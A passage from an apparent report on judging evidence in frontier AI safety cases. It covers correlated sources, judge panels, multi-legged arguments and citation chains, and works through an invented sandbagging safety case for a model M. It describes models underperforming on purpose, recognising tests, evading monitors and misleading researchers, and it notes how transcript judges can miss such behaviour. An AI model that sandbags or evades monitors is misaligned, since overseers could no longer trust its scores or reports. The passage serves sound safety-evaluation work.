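Starting levels are enough for the many minor claims in a system card. For a claim that the main conclusion depends on, the author should estimate both probabilities, with a range for each and a reason for the second. An outside reviewer should make the same estimates before seeing the author's. Barrett and colleagues recommend that order for judging which parts of a case are weakest, since reviewers who read the developer's assessment first are likely to be swayed by it.

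## What happens when several pieces of evidence share a source?

Suppose two organisations each report that a model does not sandbag, and each report is five times as likely if this is true as if it is false. If the organisations worked independently, the two reports together multiply the odds on the claim by 25. If the second organisation only copied the first, the two reports together multiply the odds by only 5, because the second report was predictable from the first.

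Both answers follow from one rule:

**ratio for both reports = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first**

The last factor is 5 if the second report is separate work and 1 if it copies the first. Multiplying the two original ratios is right only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once someone knows whether M sandbags, reading one report doesn't help them predict the other. Agreement alone isn't suspicious, since two good clocks agree because both show the right time. But if someone set one clock by the other, they will also agree when the first is wrong.

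Even a small chance that one report copies another weakens the combined evidence. Suppose each of two organisations would clear M 75% of the time if M were honest and 15% of the time if it were not. If they work independently, both are 25 times as likely to clear an honest M as a dishonest one. A 10% chance that the second report is a copy lowers that ratio to about 16, and a 50% chance lowers it to 7.6. The ratio falls because two independent organisations would both wrongly clear a dishonest M only about 2% of the time, whereas if the second report is a copy, both are wrong whenever the first is, which is 15% of the time.

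### How dependence arises in AI evaluation

An outside report may repeat information from the developer. When METR repeated Anthropic's miscount of its staff survey, the error appeared in documents from two organisations, but both figures came from one tally. Usually only part of a report relies on what the developer said. METR's conclusion about GPT-5 drew on both its own test runs and OpenAI's answers, so a reader who also counted those answers as separate evidence would count them twice.

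Several tests may share a design. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* estimates that DeepMind's eleven awareness tests amount to about three truly distinct ones. All eleven placed the model in much the same setting, as an agent on a Linux computer.

A fault in a shared scaffold would affect every test that used it, though clear examples in safety testing are hard to find. The nearest may be the Meta cybersecurity tests, where better methods sharply raised the success rate. This suggests that one weak set-up had lowered many scores. Tests that share a good scaffold also depend on it. The UK institute reports in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that its scaffold mostly stops current models from recognising a test by its environment, although they can still recognise it by the task. If a later model could recognise the scaffold, every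 test that used it would lose that protection.

Evaluation awareness is the most worrying shared cause, because it can distort tests that different organisations designed separately. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

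But awareness may not affect every test equally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that recognises one kind of test may therefore fail to recognise another. That supports varying the tests, but it doesn't justify treating them as independent.

### How much does a panel of judges add?

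Evaluators can use a panel of judge models from several companies to counter a judge's preference for its own model family. The panel adds less evidence than the same number of independent judges would, because its members tend to be wrong about the same items.

Researchers express the overlap as a number of effective votes. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and let ρ be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The variance of the panel's average error is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent judges. Since the variance of an average of independent votes shrinks in proportion to their number, the panel is worth

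**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that chose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that checked product labels for online shops.

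| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

As the number of judges (n) grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At the correlation Kohli measured, a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6 effective votes.

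Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (91%) and wrong on 29. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The "right" answers were the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

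Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). But among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed panel was right less often (91.5% of the time) than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (93.3%). Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel of weak judges can still score well on them.

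Ignoring the overlap can change a published conclusion. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers, producing 1,000 votes. The difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant when the votes were counted as 1,000 separate observations, but not when they were counted as 100 pairs. Significance disappeared in this way in up to 28% of the samples. A developer whose ten judges each read the same 100 transcripts of M should likewise treat the result as evidence from 100 transcripts.

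### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers dealt with this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. If one argument for a system's safety leaves too much doubt, they add another of a different kind. Each argument is called a leg. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two legs to argue about how often its protection software might fail.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how confident an engineer must be to rely on a single argument. Suppose a system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and an engineer has an argument that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the argument is wrong, the system could in the worst case fail every time, so any doubt about the argument adds directly to the failure rate. The engineer would need to be about 99.91% confident in the argument. The paper suggests adding another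 argument, or "leg", as one way to reduce the confidence needed in any single one.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much a second leg adds. In its example, each leg rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the evidence still leaves 10% doubt about the claim. If the assumption is false, the calculation conservatively treats the claim as false too. The doubt after one leg is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, which leaves 81% confidence.

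Now add a similar second leg, and let r be the chance that both assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat two sound legs as no better than one, so the doubt is 0.1 whenever at least one assumption holds:

**doubt = 0.1 × (1 − r) + r**

| Relationship between the assumptions | r | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|---|
| As likely to fail together as unrelated assumptions | 1% | 89.1% |
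| More likely to fail together | 5% | 85.5% |
| Always fail together | 10% | 81% |

In the last row, the second leg adds nothing. Legs of different kinds can give much more confidence than the table shows. If a testing leg gives 81% confidence and a logical proof gives 90%, together they give 98.1%, provided their assumptions are unrelated.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often unrelated, because finding one mistake suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well and have probably made others. They cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. Over more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements, even though many separate groups did the work.

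The best second piece of evidence about model M is one that could still hold if the first failed. An outside behavioural test assumes that M did not recognise it as a test. Reading the transcripts for signs of sandbagging depends on much the same assumption, because a model that recognised the test might also have been careful about what it wrote. A review of M's training records depends instead on those records being complete, so it might add more to the outside test than the transcripts do, even if it is weaker evidence by itself.

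When an argument needs all of its premises to be true, doubts that the premises share lower confidence less than independent doubts do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that calculated confidence may fall towards zero in a realistic case, but its calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If five premises are each 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is 77% if they are independent and 95% if they are always either all true or all false.

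### When good news lowers confidence

A second leg can even make matters worse. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument about a safety system. In one leg, engineers verify that the software meets its specification. In the other, they run it many times and use a test oracle to check for failures. The specification or the oracle may be wrong, and an engineer who doubts one has reason to doubt the other. They assume the worst case, in which software always passes verification against a wrong specification and a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

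The second leg often helps. In one of their examples, each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%. But with other starting beliefs, they got this result for the claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

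Adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt almost ninetyfold, even though each piece of evidence is favourable by itself. The software in this example is very unlikely to be perfect, so it would pass verification against a correct specification less than 1% of the time, whereas it would always pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong. It raises the chance that both the specification and the oracle are wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%, and if the oracle is wrong, the 10,006 tests are worthless.

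The verification helps on its own because, if the specification is correct, a pass means the software is almost certainly perfect. This gain outweighs the new doubt about the specification for someone who starts at 80% confidence, but not for someone already at 99.96%, whose confidence can hardly rise any further.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of their numbers may be unrealistic, such as the initial near certainty that the specification was correct. They take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems.

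A simpler version can arise with M. Of the 1,000 imaginary models, 800 are again honest and 200 sandbag. In this version, 40 of the sandbagging models recognise every test and always pass, while the other 160 recognise none and always fail. Each honest model passes 90% of the time, and its failures are random. The first test is just as informative as before, but later ones are not.

| Tests passed in a row | Confidence if the tests were independent | Actual confidence |
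|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| 5 | More than 99.9% | 92.2% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 87.5% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 70.9% |

The first test catches every sandbagging model that any test can catch. After that, only honest models fail, and after twenty tests about 97 of them still have a perfect record, as do all 40 sandbagging models that the tests can't catch. A model that passed 18 tests and failed two would certainly be honest. Real models' awareness of being tested is less complete than this example assumes, so the honest share of models with perfect records would probably fall more slowly. METR used similar reasoning when it commented on GPT-5.6 Sol that METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less.

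### How a claim loses its source

Readers can allow for a shared source only if they can see it, and each retelling tends to make it harder to see. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document for the case of an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model, and refers only to "a third-party evaluator". The paper's readers therefore learn of an outside organisation's decision through a developer, and aren't told which organisation it was.

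Press coverage can also make one source look like several. Radar Digital's article about the companies' talks with evaluators only summarised the Reuters story, so someone who cited both would still be relying on one piece of reporting.

An invented example shows how a claim about M could travel all the way back to its developer.

| Where the claim appears | Wording | What the reader can no longer see |
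|---|---|---|
| Developer's answer to an evaluator | "We know of no reward for underperforming." | |
| Evaluator's report | "We saw no sign that training rewarded underperformance." | The evaluator did not inspect the training |
| Newspaper | "Independent evaluator finds no sandbagging" | The statement was about training, not about M's behaviour |
| Regulator's summary | "Two outside sources report no sandbagging." | The newspaper relied on the evaluator |
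| Developer's next system card | "A regulator has confirmed that M does not sandbag." | The claim began with the developer |

Nobody in this chain has to lie. Each author shortens the previous version a little, and the claim grows stronger as its source disappears.

### Counting origins instead of citations

To find out how much evidence lies behind a set of citations, a reader can trace each one back:

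1. Write down the exact claim, and set aside any source that supports only a similar one.
2. Find the relevant passage in each cited document, and check whether its author observed the fact or took it from someone else.
3. Follow the references back to the first observation, such as a test run, a count or an interview. Note who made it, when, and on which version of the model. If the trail ends without one, record the earliest statement as an assertion.
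4. Count all the citations that lead to the same observation as one origin.
5. List what the remaining origins have in common, such as a scaffold, a set of tasks, a judge or an assumption.
6. Multiply the likelihood ratios only of origins that are unlikely to be wrong together. For the others, estimate how much each adds for someone who already accepts the rest.

The first step alone can remove most of a list of sources. DeepMind's safety case cited five papers in its discussion of how much situational awareness a model would need to cause severe harm. The reviewers found that none of them established "basic" awareness as the minimum, and one was an earlier paper by Phuong and colleagues, who also wrote the safety case.

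Suppose M's next system card cites six sources for the claim that M does not sandbag. Four are the developer's statement and three documents that repeated it. The other two are reports from laboratories that ran the same outside test with the same tasks and scaffold. A reader who gives each of the four statements a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and each of the two test reports 4.5, then multiplies all six, gets about 130, which raises confidence from 80% to 99.8%. Counting the statement once and the test once gives about 7, which raises confidence to only 96.6% and leaves 3.4% doubt instead of 0.2%.

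The second laboratory's run adds a little evidence, because it could have caught a scoring mistake by the first. The evaluator's report would count as a separate source if the evaluator had inspected the training records. Even close questioning can add evidence. METR's questions, for example, led Anthropic to correct its answer about the chain of thought.

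## What would a safety case with labelled evidence look like?

It takes a reader a long time to trace six citations about M back to two origins. The developer could save readers most of that work by recording the origin of each piece of evidence while building the case. The example below is invented, including M, its developer, the institute and all the figures.

M solved 110 of 500 laboratory-planning tasks (22%). The developer treats 50% as the level at which a model could give a novice dangerous help. To rely on the low score, the developer has to argue that M does not deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

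That claim leaves out another kind of sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back effort on safety work such as security review, where an overseer usually has to judge the result without an answer key. The developer would need separate evidence about the second kind.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Who or what observed it | Who interpreted it | Who reported it | Model version | Date | Checked independently | What would overturn it |
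|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M does not score lower when a high score would cost it something | 400 biology questions: 71% correct normally, 70% after a warning that a high score would delay M's release | The institute | The institute | The institute | M-7 | 2–6 March | The whole test | A clear drop after the warning, or signs that M disbelieved it |
| M's transcripts contain too little sandbagging to matter | 300 flags in 10,000 transcripts; 103 confirmed, none from the laboratory tasks | Judge model J-2 | J-2 and two employees | The developer | M-7 | 9–13 March | Nothing | 140 or more missed cases among the laboratory tasks |
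| M did its best on the laboratory tasks | M wrote that it should do its best in 490 of 500 runs | M | The developer | The developer | M-7 | 9 March | Only the count, by the institute | A much higher score after training on similar tasks |
| Training gave M no reason to hold back | "We know of no reward for underperforming" | The training team | The training team | The developer | All checkpoints up to M-7 | 16 March | Nothing | A reward or training document that favoured low scores |
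| The developer released the version it tested | The release log names M-7 | Release software | A release engineer | The developer | M-7 | 1 April | The institute put 50 questions to the public model and got similar scores | Answers that came from another version |

### What each row supports

The incentive test has the best source because the institute wrote, ran, scored and reported it. Random variation could mask a drop of a few points, but M would reach the danger level only if it were underperforming by 28 points.

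*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar comparison. The researchers gave models a harmless test with or without a note calling it a dangerous-capability evaluation. They counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the note, so that a wrong answer was less likely to reflect inability. A tester who copies this rule needs a second run without the note, because some of the correct answers in the first run will have been lucky. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on the selected questions would fall from 100% to about 90% in the next run, even without sandbagging. M's institute avoids the problem by counting all 400 questions.

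The test's weak point is that M may not have believed the warning. *Propensities Please* reinforced its note by first training the model on invented documents that supported it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly and found that its accuracy did not drop. But in another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. An unchanged score is weak evidence if the model misunderstood what was at stake.

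The transcript check refutes the top claim as worded, because two employees confirmed that M held back in 103 runs. The developer can still claim that M did not hold back enough to change the result. J-2 caught 70% of staged examples, so it probably missed about 44 more runs in which M held back. Even if all 44 were on laboratory tasks that M could have solved, M's true score would be only 154 out of 500, or 31%.

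To reach 50%, M must have deliberately failed 140 laboratory tasks without J-2 detecting it. That is possible if J-2 catches fewer than about 42% of real cases. A fall from 70% to 42% is not far-fetched, since GLM-5.2's catch rate fell even further when Wang and Gao gave it longer records.

The institute could read all 390 failed laboratory runs itself, which would catch anything visible that J-2 overlooked. Reading them would not help if M left no visible signs. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to sandbag on evaluations undetected.

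The safety case depends on M's statement that it would do its best. This evidence is self-report, because the institute checked only the count. J-2 read the same text, so misleading reasoning from M could invalidate both pieces of evidence.

Further training could test whether M made a full effort, without relying on anything M wrote. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a model on correct question-and-answer pairs, on the hypothesis that current reasoning models cannot hide their abilities from this kind of training. The hypothesis still needs testing. The institute could train a copy of M on correct plans for 250 of the laboratory tasks and test it on the other 250.

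A higher score would be ambiguous, because the training might have taught M something new. The institute therefore needs to compare M with models it knows are sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed unless they received a password, and another team had to tell them from harmless ones. The institute could lock copies of M in this way on easier tasks, so that they score 20% without the password instead of M's usual 80%. Suppose the training brings the locked copies back to 75% but raises M's laboratory score only from 22% to 26%. M's low score would then be unlikely to come from hidden ability, though a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that M learned in its earlier training.

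The safety case also depends on the claim about training, and the only evidence for that claim is the developer's assertion. If training rewarded low scores, M could have learned to produce them without reasoning about it, and neither J-2 nor M's own account would show this.

METR raised related doubts about two arguments in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. The first was that sandbagging would be very difficult for Opus 4 because Anthropic had trained it heavily to perform reliably. METR replied that the training might have focused on short tasks, which would do less to prevent sandbagging on long ones. The second was that a model gains little by seeming weak, because people then use it less. METR thought a misaligned model might still mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

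M's developer would therefore have to explain what it rewarded and on which tasks. It could also let the institute read the list of rewards and inspect 300 randomly chosen training episodes. If 1% of episodes had rewarded underperformance, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 5%. The institute would then have made the observation itself, though from records the developer supplied.

Claude Fable 5 shows why the row about the released version matters. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt and, in the company's own apps, passed flagged ones to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the answer itself gave no sign of a switch, which appeared only as its own entry in the logs, so testers had to search those to learn which model had replied. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a graduate-level science test when Opus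 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A version label for M should therefore include its safeguards and any fallback model. The institute's 50 questions would need the same care if they were about biology, because biology questions are the most likely to trigger a switch.

### Narrowing the top claim

If the developer refuses to let outsiders fine-tune M or read its training records, or has no time for either, it can make a smaller claim that its evidence supports.

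| Added checks, if the results are good | The most the developer can claim |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning test and inspection of training records | "M-7 did not hide enough ability to change the result of our laboratory-planning test." |
| Fine-tuning test only | "Training meant to bring out hidden ability raised M-7's score only to 26%. Nobody outside the company has checked what we rewarded in training." |
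| Inspection of training records only | "Outside inspectors found no reward for underperforming in the records they read. We have not shown that M-7 did its best on the laboratory tasks." |
| Neither | "M-7's score on biology questions did not fall when the institute warned it that a high score would delay its release. We do not know whether it did its best on the laboratory tasks." |

None of these claims covers tests of other dangers, such as cyberattacks, where M might behave differently. The last claim no longer supports the inability argument, because M's low laboratory score might not be its best. The developer could then treat M as if it had the dangerous ability and rely on safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5.6. The models passed its indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI applied its High designation while noting that further laboratory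 studies might change the conclusion.

The good incentive test should not make up for the missing checks. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. An action that fails any essential check gets no overall score, however well it does on the others. A missing check is less serious than a failed one, so for M it seems reasonable to narrow the claim instead of rejecting the case. But more biology questions cannot show what M's training rewarded.

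Developers can also lower their stated confidence without changing the scope of the claim. Anthropic did this when it raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell from the new estimate how worried to be, but not which subclaim became weaker, which a labelled table could show.

### When labels expire

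A label can stay true while the evidence stops applying. J-2 will always have flagged 300 of M-7's transcripts, but that is not evidence about a later model. Four changes should prompt the developer to review the table:

- A new checkpoint, M-8, ends the use of every test result as direct evidence about the model on sale. The statement about training also has to cover the additional training.
- A changed scaffold can give M better tools or make a test easier to recognise, so the developer has to repeat the laboratory tasks and the transcript check.
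- A changed judge makes the old 70% catch rate useless for new transcripts. If J-3 flags fewer of M-8's runs, the developer has to run J-3 on M-7's transcripts too before it can say that M improved.
- Training on the test, even by accident, means that the score may reflect memory. M may also have learned to recognise the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the July system card, shows how this works under commercial conditions. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna while the July versions stayed in use in Codex, its coding product, so two different models shared each name and OpenAI distinguished them by month. It did not repeat the self-improvement tests, because the new Sol showed similar capabilities to the July version on several other evaluations. The cybersecurity results came from near-final checkpoints, and OpenAI stated that it did no new training designed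 to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the released models.

These shortcuts seem reasonable for a modest update. But the link between the tested and released versions is an assertion by the developer, and the table should show that.

A safety margin can save a developer from repeating everything for each small update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses an alert threshold for each dangerous capability. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. M's developer could set an alert at 35% and carry its results forward while scores stayed below that. This works if the model tries its best on the tests, but a model that sandbags would stay below the alert too.

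The reviewers of DeepMind's case also point out that a safety case may depend on a model lacking abilities, such as planning, that developers are working to improve. They want developers to state how long a case should hold, what would trigger a new assessment, and how anyone would notice that the case had failed. Tests also become less reliable over time, since a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat the tests for stealth.

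Written arguments need versions for the same reason, and METR reviewed the two versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report separately.

### Evidence that has to stay private

M's training records would probably contain trade secrets. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's case, recommend controlled disclosure for such material, in which the developer states that the evidence exists, explains its role in the argument and, where possible, lets trusted outside reviewers see it. They accept that companies may need to restrict access to infrastructure layouts, details of monitors, security configurations and proprietary tests, but they object when a public case depends on private material and the developer doesn't disclose this.

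If the institute inspected M's training records, the public entry might read: "Private evidence: the list of training rewards and 300 sampled episodes. Role: the main support for the claim that training gave M no incentive to underperform. Two institute staff read all of it on 18–20 March and found no reward for underperforming. Without it, we would make a narrower claim." Readers would learn what evidence was kept private and how much the safety case depends on it, without the entry revealing any secrets.

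METR used a shorter version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. A "redaction summary statement" at the top covers the whole document in one sentence. In it, METR assures readers that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR acknowledged that it noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also said that any company could have left the project without any announcement before approving the use of its private information, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. M's developer could avoid some of these problems by marking every removal, however minor, and agreeing in advance that the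 institute may announce it if either side ends the review.

### Is labelling worth the trouble?

The most practical objection is the time and work involved. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review, and a company about to release a model will want an answer much sooner. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that new evidence could also overwhelm authors trying to keep a case current, and that they lack shared standards and good tools for updating it.

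Most labels take little effort, though, if staff record them when they run the test. The developer already knows the checkpoint, the date and the judge, and only the claims that the safety case depends on need all nine columns. Good labels could also shorten a review. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published, and think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. But fine-tuning M and inspecting its training take time and staff, and developers will cut back on them first when a deadline is close. An accurate table would then leave the developer with a narrower claim shortly before release, when it least wants one.

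Confidentiality is a harder problem. A label may itself reveal confidential details, such as which model monitors M or what kind of data the developer trained on. The developer can usually publish a general description and give reviewers the exact one, and a date or a tester's name is seldom sensitive. But the evidence that most needs checking is often the most secret. The public can learn that two people at the institute read M's training records, but it still has to trust them. Labels also make gaps in the evidence easier for critics to find. Barrett and colleagues worried that even their own criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and a table that reads "Nothing" under "Checked independently" invites more criticism.

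Some developers would fill in the table just for the sake of it. In the institute's recount of M's sentences, for example, a careless author could easily shorten "Only the count" to "Yes". The column on what would overturn each claim offers some protection, because it is hard to fill in without thinking about how the evidence could fail. A reviewer could also pick a row at random and trace it to the original files. Neither measure would stop a practised author from listing only conditions that will never occur. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to look for signs that a safety case helps an organisation understand its risks and is not just a compliance document. One such sign would be that the developer narrowed a claim because a cell in its row was empty.

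Labels may also distract readers from whether the test was any good. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had an unusually complete account of its source, but METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. In M's table, a hurried reader might see the institute's name three times in the first row and never ask whether M believed the warning. The developer could add a column explaining why each test measures the right thing, and count a result only after an outside reviewer has accepted the explanation. That would help, but judging a test is harder than checking a date, because it takes expertise and often more experiments.

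OpenAI has tried to automate part of this judgment. For GPT-5.6, it asked an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to rate from 0 to 100 whether the new model's reasoning about how it would be graded had severely undermined a test. OpenAI cautions that the rating cannot establish cause and depends on interpreting the chain of thought. If a developer filled in the validity column this way, it would contain one model's interpretation of another model's self-report, so the column would also need a label.
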